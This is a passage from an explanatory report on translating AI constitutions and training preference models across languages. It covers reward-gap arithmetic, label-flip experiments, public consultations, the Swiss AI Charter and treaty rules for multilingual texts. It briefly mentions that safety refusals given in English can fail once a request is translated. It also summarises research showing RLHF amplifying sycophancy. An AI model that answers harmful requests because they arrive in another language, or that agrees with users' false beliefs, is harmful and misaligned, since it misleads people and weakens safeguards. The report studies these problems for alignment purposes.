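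For each pattern, the reader should have the judge's reasons and the note on what the principle covers. If the judge misread a good French translation, the majority label can stand. If the translation is wrong, the translators correct it and the judge labels the 38 pairs again. If the French wording is what the participants meant, the developer should leave those pairs out of the vote until the people responsible for the constitution decide what "fair" should include.

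## What differing labels do to the trained model

Even after votes and checks by bilingual readers, some labels will depend on the language of the principle, and the developer will train on them. If the differences are random, the trained model loses a little quality. If they mostly favour one kind of response, the model learns to produce more of it.

### From labels to rewards

A label compares two responses, but the preference model has to give each response a score of its own. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, or rewards:

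P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference gives the reward gap, which is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose in many conversations like the one about Marta's parcel, one response mentions Elena's job at the pharmacy and the other leaves it out. Under the English principle, the judge prefers the discreet response in 90% of pairs. Under the Hindi principle, it prefers that response in only 60%, because it more often treats a workplace as public if any customer can see it. The reward gap between the two responses is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 under the English principle and ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 under the Hindi one.

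If the developer pools equal numbers of both labels, the discreet response wins 75% of the comparisons and the gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. That is half the English gap and almost three times the Hindi gap, so the pooled model matches neither version. Bai and colleagues' limit on labels (0.40 to 0.60) would shrink the English gap to about 0.32 and the Hindi gap to about 0.08, but the English gap would still be four times as large.

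Reinforcement learning then usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ). The table assumes the model starts out writing both kinds of response equally often.

| Labels used | Judge prefers the discreet response | Reward gap | Trained model is discreet, λ = 1 | Trained model is discreet, λ = 0.5 |
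|---|---|---|---|---|
| English principle | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% |
| Hindi principle | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% |
| Both, equally | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |

The preference model's input includes the conversation but not the principle. If the judge applies both versions of the principle to the same English conversations, nothing in that input distinguishes the two sets of labels, so the preference model learns their average. If the judge applies the Hindi principle to Hindi conversations and the English principle to English ones, the preference model can use the conversation's language to tell the two sets apart. It can then learn a gap of 2.20 for English and 0.41 for Hindi, and the final model may withhold Elena's workplace from English speakers but reveal it to many Hindi speakers.

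### Random flips and one-sided flips

Suppose that a share η of the labels flips at random, whichever response the judge originally chose. The share preferring A changes from p to

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

With 10% of labels flipped, a 90% preference becomes 82% and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A 55% preference becomes 54%. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, preferences move towards 50% without crossing it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in a small simulation in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained a reward model on one pair in which the same response was always better. When they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels, the model's preference for that response settled at about 80% or 60% respectively.

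Now suppose that 10 labels in every 100 change, all from A to B. The preference for A falls from 55% to 45%, and the gap goes from +0.20 to −0.20. The reward now favours the worse response, although the same number of labels changed as before.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that ideal training improves on the starting model whenever the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. Their guarantee for noisy labels assumes fixed error rates below one half. If the judge misread a Hindi principle only for medical requests, that assumption would fail because the errors would concentrate on one type of pair.

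Collecting more labels does not remove a one-sided shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the effect for human raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a share f of the labels comes from shifted conditions, and the shift changes the preference by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. The paper proposes a hypothesis and has no measurements, but the formula also applies to a judge that reads a version of the principle in a second language. In the Hindi example, half of the labels shift by 30 points, which moves the pooled preference by 15. If only a tenth of the labels came from the Hindi principle, the pooled preference would move by 3 points, to 87%, and the gap would be 1.90.

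A preference shift of three percentage points can still matter after reinforcement learning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% creates a reward gap of about 0.12. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses earn higher rewards on average than correcting ones. They often found such gaps in their experiments, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. The drift also depends on the starting model. If a model almost never mentions anyone's workplace, a small reward for doing so will have little effect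 because there are few such responses to reinforce. To prevent drift, they propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. A developer could do the same for disclosure in Hindi, but only after discovering that the Hindi labels favour it.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Several teams have flipped labels in existing preference data and measured how much this harmed the trained model. Most used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate preference model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the reasoning about gaps also applies to it.

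Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on conversations from Anthropic's data. GPT-5 then compared the trained model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training. The model trained on the original labels won 85.4% of comparisons. This fell to 80.4% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, and to 69.8% when 40% were. The original labels already contained some errors, so the first figure isn't an error-free baseline.

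They also tested reward models, which are closer to constitutional training. The starting model wrote 20 responses, the reward model picked the best, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the starting model's default answer. For Llama, the pick's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.3% and then to 69.7% as more labels were flipped. For the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, it fell from 63.4% to 55.5% and then to 43.9%, so with 40% of labels flipped, the reward model's picks were worse than the default answers.

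*CompassDPO* (2026) also tested random flips, on safety data. It reports that every training method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, provide the most useful comparison because they tested both kinds of flip. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's data. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped them to favour shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the two responses in a test pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

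| Labels flipped | Plain DPO, random | Plain DPO, favouring short responses | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, favouring short responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With plain DPO, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the score by one point, while flipping 10% in favour of short responses lowered it by almost twelve, leaving the model barely better than guessing. The exact values are unreliable, since plain DPO did worse with 10% one-sided flips than with 20% or 30%. But one-sided flips did more damage than random ones at every flip rate, for both plain DPO and Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO handled random flips well but fell below plain DPO once one-sided flips reached 20%, so protection against random errors may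 not help against a mistranslated principle.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, which changes the training formula to allow for a chosen share of wrong labels, has a similar limit. With 40% of labels flipped at random, their version of DPO won 85.6% of comparisons, against 69.8% for standard DPO. But the correction works only if each pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong. A judge that takes a negated principle to mean its opposite, as some did in Han and Kim's Korean test, breaks this condition because it mislabels the same pairs nearly every time.

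A developer who finds that a translation changes 10% of labels therefore can't tell from that figure whether the trained model will be worse, and needs the earlier test for flips that lean one way. The experiments may also overstate the damage at a given flip rate, because they flip labels at random on clear and close pairs alike. Translation probably changes mostly the close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm. However, a misread principle can reverse the labels on clear pairs too.

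### Does training in one language carry over to others?

The evidence suggests that preference training in one language carries over partially to others. Differing English and Hindi labels could therefore interfere with each other, even in a model that has access to the language of the text, but they would not always blend.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used DPO to teach two Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmful requests. Each training pair contained a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They varied the languages of the pairs and tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages. The table shows the percentage that received a harmful answer.

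| Languages of the training pairs | Number of pairs | 70B model, average | 70B model, Slovenian | 8B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 5.12% | 19.80% | 2.52% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.89% | 11.14% | 3.20% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.01% | 4.17% | 2.13% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.47% | 1.47% | 3.52% |

They conclude that English-only training is not enough. The larger model's results support this, especially in Slovenian, but the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large, so some of the larger model's improvement may come from the extra examples. Refusal also carries over easily between languages, while what a model learns about fairness or discretion may transfer less well.

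Other studies find that transfer is weakest in languages with little training text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety behaviour learned in high-resource languages often degrades in low-resource ones, and that most studies attribute this to uneven pretraining text. In practice, a model that refuses a request in English may answer it after translation (*How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026). *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the models' internal patterns associated with harm in English, though this evidence is correlational. Labels that the developer collects locally may matter most for these languages, but many judges are also least reliable in them.

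Preference models also transfer unevenly. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained them on English preferences from three Reddit communities and tested them on machine-translated Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs. The trained models picked the preferred response 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model. In Chinese, the gain was 1 percentage point for legal advice and 17 for simple explanations.

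The best language to train in is sometimes not English. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in eleven languages, one at a time. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, and for two Qwen models, training in Bengali helped Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili and Telugu benefited more from their own training data. Because the rewards were for reasoning, these results are only indirect evidence about preferences.

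Language can also become a cue during training. *CroCo* (2026) varied the language of the request in multilingual DPO pairs. Training worked best when the request and the preferred response were in the same language, and other arrangements did up to 4.7 points worse in French. Developers who mix languages within a preference pair should therefore check that the request and the preferred response aren't systematically in different languages.

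None of these experiments trained a model on labels that conflict between languages, like the 90% and 60% preferences in the example. Partial transfer suggests that such a model would learn two behaviours that are closer together than the labels are, but how close is unknown. A developer can also train the two behaviours to be more alike. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes MPO, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains a model to match its reward gaps in low-resource languages to those in a high-resource language such as English. In the example, MPO would raise the Hindi gap from 0.41 towards 2.20. That is the right outcome if the Hindi labels are mistakes, but if the English principle is flawed, MPO spreads the error to Hindi.

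### Bevan's constitution in eight languages

*Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, September 2024), a small project, is the closest thing to a full run of multilingual constitutional training. It used about 7,000 provocative requests in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. Bevan adapted Anthropic's instructions for criticising and rewriting responses so that each named the harm in the request, and had a model translate them into the language of the request. A language model answered each request and then rewrote its answer under the translated instructions. In one variant, it criticised the answer before rewriting it. In the preference pairs, the rewritten answer counted as the better one.

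Bevan trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on a mixture of 15% this safety data and 85% general data. GPT-4o checked each version's answers to 600 new requests. A baseline trained only on the general data gave harmful answers to 31% of them. The rate was 25% for the variant with criticism and 14% for the variant with rewriting alone. Mistral's own safety-trained version matched the variant with criticism at 25%.

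Bevan reports improvements over Mistral's safety training in six of the eight languages, and no variant except the rewriting-only one reduced harmful answers in Filipino. If the 600 requests were spread evenly, each language had 75, and a rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Bevan didn't test helpfulness, so the safer model may also have refused more harmless requests. He also didn't train an English-only version for comparison.

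The principles in this project guided the rewriting of answers, and no judge used them to choose between two responses. Bevan never compared the translated principles with one another, for example by applying the Hindi and English versions to the same answer. His results show that a developer can train a safer model with machine-translated principles, but they provide no evidence that the eight versions require the same thing.

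## From statements in many languages to one list of principles

Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. Participants send statements in their own languages, and staff turn them into a short list that a judge can apply. A statement may be translated twice and reworded before the judge reads it. If the first step changes its meaning, all the later versions can match one another and still fail to reflect what the participant wanted.

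### One German statement, step by step

Suppose a developer consults people in Germany, Spain, Britain and Korea, and the organisers work in English. Jana, a participant in Leipzig, writes "Die KI soll sichere Antworten geben." She wants answers she can rely on, as in "aus sicherer Quelle" ("from a reliable source"). But "sicher" can also mean "safe", so the English translator has to choose between the two meanings.

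| Step | What the text becomes | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Jana writes it | Die KI soll sichere Antworten geben. | The original, its language, and a sentence from Jana on what she means |
| Software translates it for voters | The AI should give safe answers. | Every translation that voters saw, with the name and version of the system and the date |
| Staff group it with similar statements | Grouped with "The AI must not give dangerous advice" | The original statements behind each group, who grouped them, and in which language they read them |
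| Staff reword it as a principle | Choose the safer response. | Every draft and the reason for each change |
| A translator puts it into German for the judge | Wähle die sicherere Antwort. | The approved text and the translators' notes |

The last line contains Jana's own word, so a German reader who compares it with the first line will probably conclude that her statement was preserved, even though the English principle in between is about harm.

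The change would affect the labels. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Response A declines to answer and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B gives the usual limit of four grams in 24 hours, cites the package leaflet and adds that people with liver disease need less. Jana would choose B. A judge that applies the English principle may well choose A, and a model trained on such labels would refuse questions that Jana wanted it to answer carefully.

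### What the votes can show

British voters see Jana's sentence only in translation. On Remesh, a commercial platform for large online discussions, participants answer an open question and then vote on one another's answers. According to the help page Remesh's *Multi-Language Conversations*, the software translates each answer into the voter's chosen language, and one discussion can have up to ten languages. The page doesn't name the translation system, describe any check of its accuracy, or specify whether the software translates a German answer into Korean directly or through English. Moderators see all answers in the discussion's primary language. The data export contains the original next to the translation, so an analyst who looks for Jana's wording can find it.

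German and British voters would be voting on different claims, but their votes could look the same. Nearly everyone wants answers to be both reliable and harmless, so 90% might agree in both countries. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a second kind of vote on Remesh, in which a participant sees two answers and picks one. These choices should be more sensitive to meaning. To a British voter, "The AI should give safe answers" and "The AI must not give dangerous advice" mean almost the same thing, so the votes should split about evenly. A German voter who thinks Jana meant reliable answers is choosing between two different claims, so German votes could lean clearly one way.

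Even a clear difference between countries wouldn't prove that the translation caused it, since Germans and Britons may simply disagree. To separate the two explanations, the organisers could show "safe answers" to a random half of the British voters and "reliable answers" to the other half. The two halves would hold the same opinions on average, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the wording. To have a good chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 90% agreement, each half needs about 200 people.

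Published vote shares may also include predicted votes. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that machine-learning models on Remesh predict each participant's agreement with every answer, presumably because participants don't have time to read them all. The main model at that time combined a language model with a statistical model of voting patterns. If it works less well in Korean than in English, it could create a difference between Korean and British voters or hide one. A comparison between languages should therefore use only the votes that people cast.

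### Moderating, merging and rewording

Statements can change a lot as they are turned into principles, even when everyone uses one language. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes in detail how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on statements and add their own. The account doesn't mention languages, and every statement it quotes is in English.

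Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements about product features and those it considered hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, which left 275. Of these, the organisers kept the statements that won enough support in both opinion groups that Polis identified, merged similar ones and reworded the results as principles.

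A bad translation could do more damage during moderation than at any later step, because a deleted statement leaves no principle for anyone to check. If Jana's sentence and another German's "Die KI soll ungefährliche Antworten geben" ("The AI should give harmless answers") both become "safe answers", a moderator who reads only English will delete one as a duplicate. A clumsy translation can also make a sensible statement look like nonsense. The organisers can look for this by comparing the share of statements that moderators kept in each language. If they kept 24% of the English statements and 12% of the German ones, a moderator who reads German should go through a sample of the deleted originals. Automatic filters can also differ between languages. Remesh's profanity filter works only in English.

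Comparing votes by language takes more participants than the American exercise had. If all 38,252 votes had fallen on the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139, or 20 per language if divided equally among seven languages. At 80% agreement, 20 votes have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a very bad translation. Polis also finds opinion groups from the pattern of votes. If German voters read several statements differently because of the translation, the software could treat them as a group with its own opinions, and the organisers might drop those statements for lack of consensus.

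The merging step is harder to check than moderation because its errors can't be traced to a single wrong word. For example, Anthropic merged three public statements, one against saying racist or sexist things, one against encouraging racism, and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. The merged principle begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism" and covers the other two statements with the verbs "says" and "discriminates".

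The principle covers encouraging sexism, which none of the three statements mentioned. It also replaces a ban with a comparison, so a judge can choose a racist response if the other one is more racist. A translator also has to notice that "least" applies to all three verbs. A careless German version could attach it only to the first, and the judge would then read the rest of the sentence as an instruction to choose a response that says racist things.

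Anthropic describes no second vote on the reworded principles, so the public's votes apply to the original statements. It considered a template that would have avoided rewording: "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X", with the participant's words in place of X. Anthropic rejected the template because the resulting constitution would have differed in style from the kind it knew would work. In a multilingual consultation, the template would let the judge read Jana's own German sentence, but the judge would then have to work out what she means by "sicher".

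Kyrychenko and colleagues used a language model to turn 185 items from earlier constitutions, public input and psychological research into principles, in the two stages described earlier. They then checked the rewording by comparing every principle with its original item. They found that 88.5% needed no change and edited the rest, about 21 principles. For example, they changed "Choose the response that seems like a friend" to "Choose the response that makes the assistant seem like a friend", because a response cannot be a friend.

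The researchers made this comparison themselves and don't report whether a second person would have flagged the same principles. They also compared sentences, not labels, so a principle could pass and still lead a judge to choose differently from the item's author. All 185 principles were in English. If two translations each went wrong as often as this rewording did, and the mistakes were independent, only about 69% of statements would get through all three steps without a mistake (0.885³ = 0.69). Nobody has measured the real figure, but because mistakes can add up across steps, the organisers need a record of each step to tell where a principle went wrong.

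### Consultations held in several languages

The Collective Intelligence Project later took its method to many countries. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes a first pilot of its Global Dialogues, in which 1,200 participants from 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes the later rounds, in which about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries took part every two months. Banks wrote this for Prolific, which recruits the participants, so it isn't an independent assessment.

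Banks says that in these rounds the organisers translated the questions into seven languages by "automated translation and human cultural adaptation". Remesh translated the participants' answers during the session so that others could vote on them. Banks doesn't explain who adapted the questions, how well they knew each language or whether anyone checked the translated answers. Before the first round, a pilot with 20 people tested the timing, the order of the questions and the software. That is an average of about three people per language, too few to find many translation problems. The process usually takes one or two weeks, which leaves little time for a team to discuss wording.

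The annual report quotes several participants in English without stating which ones wrote in English. One wrote that full government control over AI could lead to "infringements on social and personal freedom", but a reader can't tell whether "infringements" was the participant's word or the translation software's. The Collective Intelligence Project's programme page, *Global Dialogues*, promises an open dataset and invites others to build tests of AI systems from it, but doesn't mention translation. Anyone who turns these answers into principles should start from the original wording wherever the data include it.

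The questions deserve at least as much care as the answers, because an error in a question affects everyone who answers it in that language. *At the Intersection of Language and Research Design*, a set of conference slides from the translation company Multilingual Connections, gives an example from a Japanese survey. Machine translation turned "Purchased or leased a new car" into a phrase that means "purchased or rented a new car", and an editor corrected it. The company sells this kind of editing, but the example is easy to check. Later changes to a question can also cause differences between languages. On Remesh, if an organiser edits a question after the software has translated it, the change doesn't carry over to the other languages, so the organiser must edit each one by hand. If the organiser clarifies the English question but forgets the Korean one, the two groups will answer different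 questions.

By comparison, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, describes a procedure in which professional linguists first point out what will be hard to translate in each new question. Local research organisations then translate it, the linguists review the result, and the centre's staff help settle serious disputes and approve the final version. This procedure covers questions that staff write in advance, but it could not handle hundreds of free-text answers while participants wait to vote on them. A consultation that lets people vote on one another's statements therefore has to use machine translation during the session and check it afterwards. The check can be limited to statements that win enough votes to matter and those that moderators remove.

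Some organisers avoid the problem by keeping the discussion within each country. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes a dialogue on the future of the internet that Missions Publiques ran in 24 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants watched a briefing video in their own language, discussed the topic and filled in individual questionnaires. Translators could prepare the videos and questionnaires in advance, and nobody had to vote on a live translation. But a German participant could not see or support an idea from Korea, so the organisers would have to combine the countries' results themselves.

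None of these documents compares votes on the same statement under two translations, so they give no estimate of how often translation changes the outcome of a vote. The experiment with "safe answers" and "reliable answers" would give one, and it would take little extra effort in a consultation of 1,000 people if at least 400 of them vote in the same language.

### The Swiss AI Charter

Switzerland has four national languages, so a Swiss constitution for an AI model is a natural place to look for a comparison between language versions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Swiss AI Charter, which researchers from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and their partners wrote for their open language model Apertus. The Charter has eleven articles with 68 numbered clauses and draws on Swiss values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Unlike the American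 participants, the Swiss public did not contribute statements. The researchers wrote the text and then asked Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow it.

They recruited 163 people through Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and kept the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Each respondent read the full text of every article in random order and answered on a five-point scale from "Always/definitely yes" to "Always/definitely not". The last column of the table leaves out neutral answers.

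| Article | Always/definitely yes | Yes, out of all yes and no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response Quality | 75.2% | 99.4% |
| 2. Knowledge and Reasoning Standards | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 3. Respectful Communication | 70.3% | 95.4% |
| 4. Preventing Harm | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving Value Conflicts | 67.6% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional Competence Boundaries | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective Decision-Making | 61.0% | 94.9% |
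| 8. Autonomy and Personal Boundaries | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 9. Long-term Orientation and Sustainability | 59.5% | 93.6% |
| 10. Human Agency | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| 11. AI Identity and Limits | 66.1% | 95.8% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average agreement of 97.3%, but the eleven figures average 96.4%. The number of respondents is also inconsistent with the published results. With about 143 valid respondents, one answer would be 0.7% of the total, but the smallest non-zero share in the results is 0.5%, which implies about 185 answers per article. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding that most respondents approved of every article.

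The high approval also means that an agreement vote can reveal little about translation. Jana's statement could belong to Article 2, which asks for verified facts and openness about uncertainty, or to Article 4, which is about preventing harm. The two articles have almost the same approval (99.4% and 98.9%), so the survey results would hardly have changed if a translator had moved an idea from one to the other. A second task, in which respondents ranked the articles by importance, was more informative. They put Article 2 clearly first, with Articles 4 and 10 also near the top. If the German version of an article had changed its meaning, German speakers might have ranked it differently.

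Hernández-Cano and colleagues print the Charter, the survey question and the judge's instructions in English. In describing the Charter, they don't say in which language respondents read the articles, how many spoke German, French, Italian or Romansh, or whether anyone translated the text, and they report no comparison between language versions. If the 143 respondents were divided by language like the Swiss population, only about a dozen would have been Italian speakers, too few to show whether an Italian version worked differently.

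The same team did translate a quiz it produced about Switzerland, which has 9,167 questions in each of five languages. The team used automatic translation, checked a sample, and warns that the Romansh version is the least reliable. The Charter is only a little over two pages long, so translating it carefully into German, French, Italian and Romansh would have been a much smaller job.

The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It read the whole Charter, a request and one response, then rated the response from 1 to 9 without giving reasons. The researchers calculated the score by averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a 5 a probability of 0.2, a 6 0.5 and a 7 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring responses in pairs to rank them. The researchers used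 this method for 72,698 requests on controversial topics, about one in six of all requests. A classifier had picked out some of these, and the researchers had added others from two existing collections. A general reward model scored the responses to all other requests.

The training algorithm uses the share of ten reference responses, which Apertus wrote to the same request, that score no higher than the response being judged, rather than the score itself. As with choices between two responses, a German Charter would therefore affect training if it changed the order of the responses, but not if it made the judge equally stricter on all of them. Since the judge reads all 68 clauses at once, one mistranslated word would probably matter less than in Bai and colleagues' method, where the judge reads a single principle. But a mistake would also be harder to find, because the score doesn't show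 which clause the judge relied on.

The researchers validated the judge by having a model make a good response worse step by step, for example by adding false facts or spelling mistakes, and checking whether the scores fell. A judge that ignored the Charter and rewarded general quality could pass this test, so repeating it with a German Charter would not have shown whether the judge applied the German articles the same way.

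They planned to open the Charter to wider public participation. In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, mentions that several open models now judge responses by the Charter, but doesn't say which languages they read it in. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the announcement of the next version, doesn't mention the Charter. A separate exercise by EPFL and the University of Geneva involved the public more directly. EPFL's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), says that 40 citizens drew up 20 proposals in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents. Both covered only French-speaking Switzerland. Similar assemblies could work in the other language regions, but someone would then have to decide whether a proposal from Lausanne and one from Lugano mean the same thing.

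### Testing the drafts before ratification

Organisers can find many of these problems by running the judge on draft principles before participants approve the final list. The flip test described earlier compares the judge's labels under each language version, but it doesn't check whether the principle matches the statements it is based on. If a translator replaces "sicherere" with a phrase about physical harm, the German and English labels may match on every pair even though both versions leave out Jana's wish for reliable answers.

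1. When a statement reaches the shortlist, its author chooses the better response in about five pairs, in the author's own language. Jana's choice of the paracetamol answer would show that she doesn't mean refusal.
2. Translators produce each draft principle in every participating language, using the team method that survey researchers use and the authors' choices as notes.
3. The organisers collect about 200 pairs for each principle, most of them pairs that the principle can decide. In the American exercise, Anthropic used the same requests for the public's constitution and its own, and later called this a likely mistake because some public principles may have had no relevant requests.
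4. The judge labels every pair under every language version, twice and in both orders. For 20 principles in eight languages, this takes 20 × 8 × 200 × 2 × 2 = 128,000 judgements, fewer than the number of harmlessness labels in Bai and colleagues' original experiment.
5. The organisers flag a version if its labels differ from the English ones clearly more often than two identical runs do, or if the flips lean towards one kind of response. Twenty principles and seven languages other than English give 140 comparisons, so the threshold needs the stricter standard for multiple tests mentioned earlier.
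6. They also compare the judge's labels with the authors' choices. To get more cases, they can put the original statement into Anthropic's unused template and see whether the judge labels the pairs as it does under the reworded principle.
7. Flagged principles go back to participants in every language.

Participants should see the response pairs whose labels differ, as well as the disputed sentences. Few people can judge whether "sicherere" is a good translation of "safer", but anyone can decide which answer about paracetamol they would want. About 30 people per language are enough to find large differences. Bilingual readers should check the translated pairs first, so that a mistake in a response doesn't look like a difference of opinion.

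If 27 of 30 Germans and 26 of 30 Koreans choose the answer with the dose, both groups want the same thing and the problem is the wording. The translators can correct it and run the test again. If 25 of 30 Germans choose it but only 10 of 30 Koreans do, a better translation won't help. The organisers can drop the principle for lack of consensus, as the American exercise did with disputed statements, or ask participants whether a narrower rule would suit both groups.

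Jana's statement would probably become two drafts, "Choose the response whose claims are better supported" and "Choose the response that is less likely to lead to someone suffering physical harm". Participants should then vote on both drafts in their own languages, with the paracetamol pair and its intended label shown beside them. The earlier votes were for "safe answers", so they don't count as approval of either draft.

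## Which language version decides when versions differ

Suppose participants approved a constitution in German, English, Spanish and Korean, and the judge later labels some pairs differently under the German text than under the English one. If nobody decided in advance which text counts, the labels will come from whichever version the software puts in the prompt, usually the English one.

### Four ways to adopt a constitution

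The adopters can make **one version binding** and publish the others for information. *Multilingualism and Multijuralism*, which discusses EU law, calls this the weak form of multilingualism. A dispute then has a definite answer, and the developer has only one text to amend and audit. But people who read only a translation may misunderstand what the model learns, and those who write the binding language well have the most influence over amendments.

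A single language can also exclude most of the public. In a book about its own work, the Court of Justice of the European Union cites estimates that communicating only in English includes 13% to 45% of adults in the EU, presumably depending on how well they need to know English, while using all the official languages includes 97% to 99%. But the binding text needn't be in English. If most of the statements came from German participants, a German text would be closer to what they wrote.

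In the strong form, several versions are equally binding. No community has to accept a mere translation, and one version can clarify another. For example, the German "sicherere" can also mean "more certain", but the English "safer" rules out that sense. However, nobody can rely on their own version alone, and whoever reconciles the versions gains influence. According to a commentary on Article 37 of the UN Watercourses Convention, courts often prefer the text that seems clearer or is in the language they know better. Switzerland combines the strong and weak forms. The German, French and Italian texts of its federal laws are equally binding, while Romansh translations are only for information.

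Drafters can also **write the versions together**, so that none is a translation. Canada has prepared federal bills this way since the late 1970s. As with advance translation, drafters find problems while they can still change the English wording. The adopters still have to decide which text counts. Joint drafting is also hard in more than a few languages, and communities without a drafter taking part still get a translation.

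Finally, **each language community can adopt its own binding text**. This lets communities make different choices, but they lose a common standard. One language can also span several communities. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and participants from one of them could end up writing the rules for all the others. The developer may also be unable to keep the model's behaviour in each language separate, since preference training in one language partly carries over to others.

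### What treaty law provides

States have long had this problem with treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, has a general rule for it in Article 33. The text that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, provides has four parts:

1. When states have formally adopted a treaty in several languages, each text has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that a particular text prevails.
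2. A version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty or the parties so decide.
3. The terms are presumed to mean the same in every authentic text.
4. If no text prevails and the ordinary methods of interpretation leave a difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

Treaty interpretation ordinarily starts from the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, and can draw on the drafting records. Suppose the English "Choose the fairer response" and a French version with "la plus juste" are equally binding. If another principle already rewards accuracy, "juste" probably means "even-handed" here rather than "correct". If not, the interpreter can consult the participants' original statements. If those don't help, "even-handed" reconciles the texts, because both "fair" and "juste"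 can mean it.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 33 settles. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that it provides a "mere veneer of certainty". *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* finds little practical guidance on when to compare the texts or how to resolve a difference between them. Condon, in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, finds that World Trade Organization practice diverges significantly from the rule. A constitution that copied Article 33 would have a sensible default, but it would still need a procedure and someone to carry it out.

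### Stauder and the butter coupons

In February 1969 the European Commission allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on certain welfare schemes. To prevent abuse, buyers had to present a coupon, but the decision's four official language versions described the coupon differently.

| Version | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
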